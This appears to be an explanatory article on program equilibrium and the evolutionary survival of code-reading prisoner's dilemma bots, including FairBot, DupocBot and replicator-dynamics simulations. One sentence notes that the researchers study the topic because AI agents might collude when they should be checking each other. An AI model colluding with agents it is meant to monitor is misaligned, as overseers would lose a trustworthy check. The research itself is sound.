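# How programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code fare in evolving populations

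## Code-reading programs and survival in a population

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly using the prisoner's dilemma, because exchanging code makes cooperation possible there between players who meet only once. That result concerns two players. Evolutionary game theory studies how the shares of competing strategies in a population change when strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. Researchers can use it to study whether a cooperative program would spread and last in a large population where new programs keep appearing.

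In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player's payoff is T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. All the examples here use T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = -1, the values in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

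| Own action | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | -1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, whatever the opponent does. Each player therefore always does better by defecting, but if both defect they get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

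### Origins of the program game

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which programs meet as strangers but can read each other's code. The idea came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested games between players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads. Howard's entry cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. To make this comparison, the program has to contain a description of itself. It can do so, even though the description would seem to need more room than the program has, if it consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program can then check both halves of the opponent's text against the quoted half of its own. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

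R. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard learned of just before going to press. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes McAfee's version as a formula in recursion theory, the branch of logic that studies what programs can compute. The program also appears in Rubinstein's *Modeling bounded rationality* (1998) and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the subject its central concept.

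A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Write u(A, B) for the payoff to program A when it meets program B. Then two copies of A form a program equilibrium if

u(A, A) ≥ u(B, A) for every program B.

The copy-recognising program passes the test easily. It defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so a player who switches to one gets at most 0 instead of 2.

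Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, which makes program equilibrium look rather permissive. There is a program equilibrium for any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing actions, at random if they like, provided each player gets at least the amount the opponent cannot take away (here, 0). The definition doesn't select among these equilibria, which include one in which both players defect, one in which both cooperate, and one in which the first player always cooperates and the second does so a third of the time, for payoffs of 0 and about 2.67.

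### Five reference programs

Most of the later literature uses a small set of programs, several of which got their usual names from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). CooperateBot cooperates and DefectBot defects, whatever they read. CliqueBot is McAfee and Howard's copy-recogniser. It is fragile because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

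FairBot was meant to fix this problem by cooperating with any program that it finds will cooperate with it, however that program is written. PrudentBot adds a second test, that the opponent must also defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test because it always cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against it and scores 3 points, which FairBot forgoes by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with the example of a cold virus, which can be described as an unconditional cooperator in a suitable dilemma, though nobody feels they owe it anything.

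The table gives the payoff to the program named at the left of each row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | -1 | -1 | 2 | -1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only CooperateBot ever receives -1. The other four are unexploitable, which means they never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. When CliqueBot plays either of the two proof-seeking programs, both players get 0, even though all three programs are built to cooperate. CliqueBot defects because its opponent's source code differs from its own, and the proof-seeking program defects because it finds no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate.

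### How FairBot cooperates with its own copy

The entry of 2 for FairBot against FairBot needs an argument. If each program tries to find out what the other will do by running it, the simulations nest without end, as Howard already noticed. There are two known ways to avoid this regress.

The first replaces running the opponent's code with proving facts about it. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, working in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are strong enough to express facts about programs and proofs. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From FairBot's code alone, the system can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true, because a FairBot that finds the proof cooperates. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever such a system proves "if P is provable, then P",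 it also proves P. Both copies therefore find a proof of P and cooperate, and neither has to wait for the other to finish. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, show that the two programs need not have identical code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B the reverse. The two codes yield "if A is provable, then B" and "if B is provable, then A". Together these give "if A-and-B is provable, then A-and-B", so by Löb's theorem A-and-B is provable and both programs cooperate.

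The argument leads to cooperation because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Without this default, mutual defection would look just as consistent. A program that instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects will, by the same logic, defect against a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues include this program in their set under the name CupodBot.

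A search through all possible proofs may never end, so FairBot without a limit on its search is not quite a program. Critch therefore limited the length of the proofs and proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. The resulting program, DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates with its copy at every limit above some threshold. PrudentBot is harder to adapt because its second test requires a proof that an opponent's search *fails*, for instance that a copy of PrudentBot facing DefectBot finds no proof of cooperation. The unlimited version finds such proofs in a stronger system, which adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues found that, under a length limit, whether PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot depends on an open question about how long such proofs must be. If they do not fit within the limit, PrudentBot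 defects in both matches. The 2s in its row are therefore certain only for the unlimited version.

The second solution still runs the opponent's program but makes sure that the simulation stops. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a FairBot that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent on its own code and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulated program has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with certainty, after 1/ε programs on average (20 if ε is 0.05). The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so the top one cooperates too. Against DefectBot, this FairBot cooperates in a fraction ε of matches, so it loses ε per match on average and DefectBot gains 3ε. Switching to DefectBot is profitable only if 3ε exceeds 2, so two copies of this FairBot form a program equilibrium as long as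 ε is at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same bound for slightly different payoffs.

### The replicator equation

To move from two players to a population, suppose that a very large number of programs meet in random pairs and that each type grows according to its payoff. Let xᵢ be the share of type i. Its expected payoff fᵢ is the average of u(i, j) over all types j, weighted by their shares, and f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. The replicator equation is

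dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A type that earns more than the average grows as a share of the population, at a rate proportional to its current share and to how far its earnings exceed the average. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, so the equation cannot introduce programs that were absent at the start.

In a population of 90% DefectBot and 10% FairBot, FairBot earns 2 in the 10% of its matches that are against other FairBots and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. DefectBot earns 0 against everyone. The population average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02. FairBot's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.018, and DefectBot's changes by 0.9 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.018. After one step of one time unit, the population is 11.8% FairBot and 88.2% DefectBot.

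Repeating the step spreads FairBot through the whole population, but slowly at first. For a FairBot share x, the equation reduces to dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x). The x² term keeps early growth slow because FairBots gain only from meeting each other, which seldom happens when they are rare. Starting from 1%, FairBot needs about 51 time units to reach one half, and starting from 0.1%, about 502. Going from one half to 99% then takes fewer than three. In a finite population, the first FairBot has no other FairBot to meet and gets the same payoff as the DefectBots, so chance decides whether it leaves descendants.

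Howard did a similar calculation for a tournament in which five defectors and five copy-recognisers each play everyone else once. With Howard's payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), each defector scores 9 points and each copy-recogniser scores 13. With the payoffs used here, they would score 0 and 8.

The simulating FairBot has more trouble spreading when it is rare because it cooperates with DefectBots with probability ε. At share x among DefectBots, it earns 2x − ε(1 − x) and DefectBot earns 3εx, so it grows only when x exceeds ε/(2 − 2ε). For ε = 0.05, this threshold is about 2.6% of the population, and selection removes the simulating FairBot below it. The proof-based FairBot has no such threshold, at least when searching for proofs doesn't reduce its payoff.

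### Invasion, evolutionary stability and neutral drift

Invasion is the growth of a type that starts at a very small share. A resident program A is evolutionarily stable if it can drive out any rare newcomer B by earning more than B does. Howard takes the idea from the work of Maynard Smith and Price (1973) on animal conflict. If B has a share m, then A does better when

(1 − m) u(A, A) + m u(A, B) > (1 − m) u(B, A) + m u(B, B).

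For very small m, nearly all matches are against A, so those payoffs decide the comparison unless they are equal. A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other program B, one of two conditions holds:

1. u(A, A) > u(B, A), or
2. u(A, A) = u(B, A) and u(A, B) > u(B, B).

When both comparisons end in ties, selection favors neither type, and the replicator equation keeps their shares constant. In a finite population the shares still change, because some programs happen to leave more copies than others. This random change in the shares of equally successful types is called neutral drift.

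In the table of payoffs, the column under a program's name lists what every type earns against it. In the CliqueBot column, the resident gets 2 and everyone else gets 0 or less. The first condition therefore holds against any program with a different text, and Howard was right to conclude that small groups of invaders would die out. Biologists discuss a related mechanism called the green-beard effect, in which a gene produces both a visible label and kindness towards others who carry the label. Cheats can exploit this by carrying the label without being kind. They cannot exploit CliqueBot in this way because its label is the whole program, including the part that makes it cooperate with its copies.

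This stability has a drawback, because every variant of CliqueBot shares it, even variants that differ only by a space. If two variants have shares x and 1 − x, they earn 2x and 2(1 − x), so the more common one drives out the other. Barasz and colleagues compare such a population to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A better program has no more chance of invading than a worse one, and residents defect even against a copy of themselves with a typo corrected.

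In FairBot's column, DefectBot and CliqueBot get 0 and selection removes them, but CooperateBot and PrudentBot get 2, the same as FairBot. FairBot also fails the second condition, because it earns 2 against CooperateBot and CooperateBot earns 2 against its own copy. FairBot is therefore not evolutionarily stable. PrudentBot does keep CooperateBot out, since CooperateBot gets -1 against it, but PrudentBot ties with FairBot in every pairing of the two, so it is not evolutionarily stable either. Howard's conclusion about invaders holds for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but not for the more flexible programs that came later.

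### Why program equilibrium does not settle survival

Two copies of DefectBot form a program equilibrium, since neither player can earn more than 0 by switching programs. Yet FairBot, PrudentBot and CliqueBot can each invade a population of DefectBots, because each ties with the residents and does better against copies of itself. Program equilibrium has no counterpart to the second condition because it only covers one player's deviation against a fixed opponent, not what deviators earn against each other.

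Another gap is that Tennenholtz's inequality allows ties. Two copies of FairBot satisfy it even though either player could switch to CooperateBot without lowering their payoff. Critch paraphrases the definition more strictly, so that any replacement must lower the payoff; CliqueBot meets that version, but FairBot does not. The difference hardly matters between two players who choose their programs deliberately, because a player with nothing to gain has no reason to switch. In a population, however, new types arrive by error or experiment, and those that tie can accumulate. CooperateBot survived in 962 of the 1,000 populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated with a library of eight programs, alongside the DupocBot that protected it from defectors. If such naive cooperators become common enough, defectors can then invade.

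A tie between two types can also disappear when a third is present. FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 2 in any mixture of the two. In a population of 50% FairBot, 20% PrudentBot and 30% CooperateBot, FairBot still earns 2, but PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. PrudentBot therefore earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, and CooperateBot earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. The average is 1.88, so the shares of FairBot and PrudentBot both grow while CooperateBot's shrinks, and PrudentBot's grows faster than FairBot's.

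Adding more types of program to a population can reverse almost any ranking. Barasz and colleagues observe that for every program X, one can write another that cooperates with everyone except X, so no program does best against all opponents. They think such spiteful programs are unlikely to arise naturally, which is plausible but depends on an assumption about where new programs come from. Anyone claiming that FairBot survives therefore has to specify which programs it competes with, their starting shares and how new ones enter.

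## Working out who cooperates with whom and running the selection model

To test whether a program survives, a researcher starts with a fixed list of programs, called the library. The researcher works out what each program does against every program in the library, including a copy of itself, and converts the actions into payoffs. The resulting table describes an ordinary game in which choosing a program is a single move. The researcher can then list the game's equilibria and use the replicator equation to find which ones a population reaches from many different starting mixes.

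Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey the general form of this method in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. Researchers have also applied it to auctions, financial markets and poker. They point out that every result holds only relative to the strategies in the list, which are nearly always a small part of those players could use. This limitation matters a good deal for program games because the number of possible programs is infinite.

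Duclaux and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for a library of eight programs. They are interested in the outcome partly because they worry about collusion, in which AI agents cooperate with each other when they should be checking each other.

### The eight programs

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's action |
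| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
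| CupodBot | Defects only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent defects against it |

Some of these bots come from a 2013 programming contest. TitForTatBot is named after Tit for Tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that copies the opponent's previous move. Here the players meet only once, so TitForTatBot instead looks at how the opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. MirrorBot, which copies whatever its opponent does against MirrorBot, does not compete. EBot uses it only as a test case.

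The four simulating programs avoid endless nesting because they run the opponent against simple test programs rather than against themselves. Their outcomes are easy to trace by hand. For example, when TitForTatBot meets DBot, it runs DBot against CooperateBot. DBot defects in that run because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so TitForTatBot defects. DBot runs TitForTatBot against DefectBot, where TitForTatBot defects, so DBot cooperates. TitForTatBot gets 3 and DBot gets -1. Oddly, DBot's rule also makes it cooperate with DefectBot, because DefectBot defects against DefectBot.

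Eight programs make 36 pairings to settle. The table below shows the payoff to the program at the left of each row, and the column headings omit the ending "Bot". Asterisks mark two pairings whose outcome nobody has been able to establish; their payoffs follow a convention explained later.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | D | O | E | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 | 2 | 2 |
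| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | -1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | -1 | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1* | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | -1 | 3 | -1 | 2 | -1* | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | -1 | 0 |

### Establishing the outcomes

The behavior of the proof-based programs is harder to work out. Their searches are finite, so one could run them in principle, but there are far too many possible proofs to check in practice. The researcher therefore has to prove what the programs would do.

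For programs with unlimited proof searches, an algorithm can work out how any two "modal agents" act towards each other. Barasz and colleagues define these as programs whose actions depend only on what a formal system can prove about the opponent's behavior towards them and towards simpler programs. In round 0, the algorithm treats every statement as provable. In each later round, it treats a statement as provable if it held in all the earlier rounds. The actions eventually stop changing, and the programs really take those final actions. Two FairBots cooperate in every round. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in round 0, but DefectBot defects there, so FairBot defects from round 1 onwards.

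The same calculation shows why PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for its second test. In round 0 PrudentBot cooperates even with DefectBot. If the second test used only Peano Arithmetic, PrudentBot's own copy would fail it because of that round, and the two would defect against each other from round 1 onwards. The stronger system leaves round 0 out of the test, so two PrudentBots keep cooperating.

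This method does not account for proof length, so Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcomes for length-limited programs one pair at a time. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) listed the pairing of DupocBot with CupodBot as an open problem, and its solution is short. Swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in the formal system gives another valid proof of the same length, because the system's axioms treat the two symbols alike. The swap also turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, so when the two meet, their searches are mirror images. Both searches therefore succeed or both fail, and the programs take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 3 and CupodBot -1.

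Arguments like this are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues also described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone. If DIMCID finds its proof, it defects, which makes the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" trivially true because DIMCID does not cooperate. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore finds the proof and defects against any opponent.

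To guard against such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their programs, formal system and proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small piece of software, the kernel, checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this does not weaken the results, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs. A human reader still has to judge whether ten key definitions describe the intended programs. About 96,000 of the lines prove that when a statement has a proof of a certain length, the system can also prove, at moderate extra length, that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger form of this fact. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a similar Lean library of nine programs, with all 45 outcomes proved by hand. An AI pipeline then proved 40 of them again without help.

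The machine-checked outcomes still assume that both programs have the same limit on proof length and that this limit is large enough. For many pairings, the theorems show that a sufficient limit exists but do not give its size.

### Outcomes that remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine are undecided for the same reason, which the pairing of DupocBot with DBot illustrates.

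DBot runs DupocBot against DefectBot. DupocBot looks for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, finds none because the statement is false, and defects. DBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that DBot cooperates. Such a proof has to establish that DupocBot's own search against DefectBot fails, meaning that no proof of up to k symbols shows that DefectBot cooperates. Checking all the proofs of that length one by one would take far more than k symbols. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it also enlarges the search that the proof has to cover.

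There is no general guarantee that a shorter way exists. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it does not. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If the system could always certify the result of a failed search within that search's limit, there would be a proof of at most k symbols that this program defects, and the program would have found it. So for at least some failed searches, certifying the result takes a proof longer than the search's limit.

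It is unknown whether DupocBot's search against DefectBot is among them. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if DupocBot finds its proof about DBot, then the formal system can prove in about k symbols that it contains no contradiction of about k symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such consistency proofs must be at least as long as a fixed power of k, but nobody knows whether a length of about k is enough. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by moving to a stronger system, but that doesn't work with a fixed limit on proof length.

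In the eight-program library, the problem affects DupocBot's pairings with DBot and EBot. Both depend on the same failed search, so it is reasonable to settle them together. In their main analysis, Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that DupocBot finds no proof. DupocBot then defects against both programs while they cooperate, and earns 3 points each time. They also repeat the analysis under the opposite assumption, which makes both pairings end in mutual cooperation.

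### The equilibria of the library

The next step is to find all equilibria of the game in the payoff table. An equilibrium can be mixed, meaning that a player picks programs with certain probabilities, which can also be read as shares of a population. "Equilibrium" has a narrower meaning here than in Tennenholtz's definition, because a player can only switch to another of the eight programs.

Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points that can be mixed to produce all the others. They form three separate groups, called components, and the probability of mutual cooperation is constant within each. It is 1 in the largest, 11/18 in another and 0 in the third.

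The payoff table shows which fully cooperative populations are equilibria. Suppose a population contains CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot in shares c, t and d. All three cooperate with one another, so everyone earns 2. A DefectBot would earn 3c, which is no more than 2 as long as c is at most 2/3. An OBot would earn 2c + 3t, because TitForTatBot cooperates with it and gets nothing back, so 2c + 3t must not exceed 2. None of the other programs sets a tighter limit. Under these two conditions, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can together make up at most 8/9 of the population, with shares of 2/3 and 2/9. Every fully cooperative equilibrium therefore contains at least 1/9 DupocBot. No other program is needed in all of them, since a population of only DupocBots is also a fully cooperative equilibrium.

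In the fully defecting component, players use DefectBot alone or mix it with up to a third OBot. If OBot's share were above a third, CooperateBot would start to gain, since OBot cooperates with it.

The partly cooperative component consists of one equilibrium, with 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot. Each earns 1.5 on average. DupocBot would also earn 1.5 against this mixture, but it earns 2 against its own copies, while the mixture earns only 5/6 against DupocBot. The mixture therefore fails the second condition for evolutionary stability.

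### Selection from random starting mixes

We cannot tell from a list of equilibria which one a population will reach. If all eight programs start with equal shares, DupocBot earns 1.875 on average, TitForTatBot 1.625 and OBot 1.375. These three grow because they earn more than the population average of about 1.03. The other five earn less and shrink, DBot fastest because its average payoff is 0.

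The table also shows that DupocBot earns at least as much as TitForTatBot against each of the eight programs, and one point more against OBot and CupodBot. DupocBot never does worse than CupodBot either. Under the replicator equation, its share can therefore only rise relative to the shares of TitForTatBot and CupodBot, whatever the starting mix.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting mixes at random and followed each under the replicator equation. All 1,000 ended in the fully cooperative component, with an average payoff of 2.

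| Programs present at the end | Runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot, TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot, TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot | 8 |
| CooperateBot, DupocBot | 7 |

DupocBot was present at the end of every run, with a share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot survived alongside it in 962 runs. A program counts as present if its share is at least one in a million. Some cut-off is needed because the replicator equation never reduces a share to exactly zero.

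To decide whether a run had finished, Duclaux and colleagues compared the population at 50,000 and 100,000 time units. They required that the shares had changed by less than one in a million, that no program earned noticeably more than the average, and that every program was either practically absent or earning the average. These tests alone would miss a slow takeover. If one program in ten million is a DupocBot and the rest are DefectBots, DupocBot's advantage over the average is only about 0.0000002, so the population looks settled even though DupocBot's share is growing. The researchers therefore also checked for rare programs that do better against their own copies than the population does against them. When they found one, they extended the run to ten million time units and, if necessary, to a billion.

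All 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.6% to 100% for the proportion of starting mixes that lead to it. The interval applies only to this library, this payoff table and this way of drawing the starting mixes.

### How the library changes the result

Duclaux and colleagues varied the library themselves. Removing CupodBot made no difference. They then added two programs designed to make trouble, which they call trolls. DupocTrollBot defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, while CupodTrollBot defects only against CupodBot. Finally, they added CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and DIMDID, which defects if it can prove that its own defection implies the opponent's.

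| Library | Undecided searches | Runs reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CupodBot) | fail | 100% |
| Eight programs | fail | 100% |
| Eight programs | succeed | 95.9% |
| Ten programs (with both trolls) | fail | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs (with trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID) | fail | 100% |

DupocTrollBot does damage by cooperating with DefectBot. DefectBot earns 3 against it, while DupocBot earns 0. In a few runs, this made DupocBot very rare by the time DupocTrollBot died out, and the population was then mostly DefectBot and OBot. From then on, DupocBot gained only from meeting its own copies. Of the 25 runs that did not reach full cooperation, 23 were still at full defection after a billion time units.

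Among programs that always defect against it, DupocBot needs about 1/(2x) time units to grow from a small share x to one half. If it had not reached one half after a billion time units, its share must have fallen below roughly one in two billion. A population of a million programs would have lost its last DupocBot long before that. The equation allows DupocBot to recover from shares too small to exist in a population of ordinary size, and a run in which this happens still counts as a success for cooperation.

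With CIMCIC in the library, every run again reached full cooperation, and CIMCIC survived in all of them. CIMCIC behaves the same as DupocBot towards the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot does not recognize CIMCIC and so cooperates with it. Part of the recovery may be due to proof-based cooperators starting with a larger share of the population. With random starting shares, DupocBot starts with an average of a tenth of the population among ten programs, while DupocBot and CIMCIC together start with an average of a sixth among twelve.

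The two undecided pairings matter about as much as the trolls. If DupocBot finds its proofs, it gets 2 instead of 3 from DBot and EBot, and those two programs get 2 from it instead of losing a point. In a population with equal shares, DupocBot's lead over the average then drops from 0.84 to 0.53. DupocBot also loses its advantage over TitForTatBot, which still gets 3 from both programs. In this version, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting after a billion time units. The game also has two more partly cooperative equilibria, where the probability of mutual cooperation is 14/27 and 43/147, but no population ended up at either.

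Duclaux and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on how the undecided searches turn out. That seems right for the main finding, that most populations reach cooperation and DupocBot sustains it. But the stronger claim, that *every* sampled population reaches cooperation, holds under only one of the two assumptions about an open problem in logic.

They also give a reason for not using a much larger library. A strictly dominated program, one that some alternative outscores against every opponent, cannot appear in an equilibrium, so adding such programs does not change the set of equilibria. This is correct, but a program that is bound to disappear can still raise some opponents' payoffs before it does, and so influence which equilibrium the population reaches. Neither troll appears in any fully cooperative equilibrium, yet adding them changed the outcome in 25 populations.

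The same difficulty arose earlier in contests between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for Tat owes much of its fame to a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 with 63 entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant that originally came third won another 31%. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favorable to Tit for Tat, which remained hard to beat as long as the original entries were in the majority. They also criticize testing new strategies against small and unrepresentative sets of opponents. A tournament ranks strategies by average score and involves no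 selection, but its scores come from the same kind of table.

Researchers can extend a library as they go. Wellman and colleagues describe an approach in which the researcher uses the results of each analysis to search for further strategies, adds them, and analyzes the game again. PrudentBot is an obvious candidate to add here. It is in none of the four libraries, even though Duclaux and colleagues worked out how it would fare against all their programs. In a cooperative mix of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from TitForTatBot. Its payoff from DupocBot is another of the undecided outcomes. Let c and d be the shares of CooperateBot and DupocBot in the mix. If PrudentBot and DupocBot both defect, PrudentBot earns 3c, no more than DefectBot would. If both cooperate, it earns 3c + 2d, which is more than the residents' 2 whenever CooperateBot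 is over twice as common as TitForTatBot. In that case, many of the equilibrium mixes among the eight programs would no longer be equilibria.

### What the starting mixes assume and what the equation leaves out

Duclaux and colleagues drew their starting mixes uniformly, so every possible division of the population among the eight programs was equally likely. Each program starts with an eighth of the population on average, and the probability that a given program starts with more than a share s is (1 − s)⁷. DefectBot therefore starts with more than half the population in only about eight draws in 1,000, and with more than 90% in one draw in ten million. DupocBot starts with less than 0.1% in about seven draws in 1,000.

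The sample therefore contains almost no populations in which nearly everyone defects and the first readers have just appeared. These populations matter most for understanding how cooperation between programs gets started, so anyone studying that question should choose such starting points deliberately. Uniform draws are better suited to situations in which many kinds of program arrive at the same time in comparable numbers, and nobody knows which will be common.

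A uniform draw also depends on how one counts programs. Listing two versions of DefectBot that differ only in a comment would raise the average starting share of unconditional defectors from one eighth to two ninths, even though both versions behave identically.

The other limitation is that the replicator equation leaves out neutral drift and mutation, which introduces new programs. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what happens when mutation continues. Their players meet repeatedly and respond to each other's earlier moves without reading any code. Mutation could make strategies more complex without limit, and the populations kept swinging between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen argue that how mutation explores new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than the strategies' sophistication does.

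Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, count a final population with 65% CooperateBot in their runs as just as settled as one with 5%. Both populations earn 2 throughout, but at 65%, a rise of two percentage points in CooperateBot's share would let DefectBot gain.

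## Checking whether naive cooperators can drift in and let defectors follow

### CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot together

The two-thirds limit on CooperateBot already appears in a population with only three types: CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, in shares c, d and f that add up to 1. If reading code costs nothing, their average payoffs are

- CooperateBot: 2(c + f) − d = 2 − 3d
- DefectBot: 3c
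- FairBot: 2(c + f) = 2(1 − d)

CooperateBot and FairBot score 2 against each other and against their own copies. Their scores differ only against DefectBot, where CooperateBot gets one point less than FairBot, so FairBot's lead equals d, the share of DefectBots in the population. Once the last defector is gone, the lead is zero and selection no longer reduces CooperateBot's share.

As in the larger library, a rare DefectBot earns 3c, where c is CooperateBot's share of the population, and spreads if 3c is greater than 2. When CooperateBot makes up 60% of the population, DefectBot earns 1.8 and dies out, but at 70% it earns 2.1 and spreads.

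It is possible to work out where such an invasion ends without simulating it. While any defectors are present, the replicator equation makes 1/f fall at a rate of 2d and the natural logarithm of f/c rise at a rate of d, so the quantity

1/f + 2 ln(f/c)

stays constant. The table follows three invasions, each starting with a trace of DefectBot in a mix of CooperateBot and FairBot.

| CooperateBot before | Peak share of DefectBot | Lowest average payoff | CooperateBot after |
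|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 1.98 | 63% |
| 80% | 18% | 1.53 | 45% |
| 90% | 65% | 0.40 | 10% |

In all three cases the defectors deplete the CooperateBots they exploit and then disappear. FairBot's share never falls, because FairBot earns 2fd more than the population average. The damage depends heavily on how far CooperateBot has drifted when a defector appears. An invasion just past the threshold is barely noticeable, whereas one that starts from 90% CooperateBot temporarily wipes out most of the gains from cooperation.

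If drift has removed every FairBot, DefectBot takes over, and cooperation can return only when a new FairBot appears. A lone FairBot earns no less than the DefectBots, and once there are two or more FairBots, they earn more. In a population of 100, a new FairBot's chance of taking over is therefore greater than the 1% a neutral newcomer would have.

This recovery depends on FairBots appearing, and a program that searches for proofs differs greatly from one that always defects. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar obstacle among simulated robots that could evolve to help each other. Reciprocators never arose spontaneously, and nearly all the evolved robots were defectors. When the researchers added about one reciprocator per generation by hand, reciprocity lasted in all 15 runs and led to fairly high levels of helping.

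### How likely CooperateBot is to drift past the threshold

Suppose a population consists of 99 FairBots and one CooperateBot. Everyone earns 2, so the number of CooperateBots is as likely to go up as down, and its expected value stays at 1. The probability p that the number reaches 67 before it reaches 0 therefore satisfies 67p = 1, which makes p about 1.5%.

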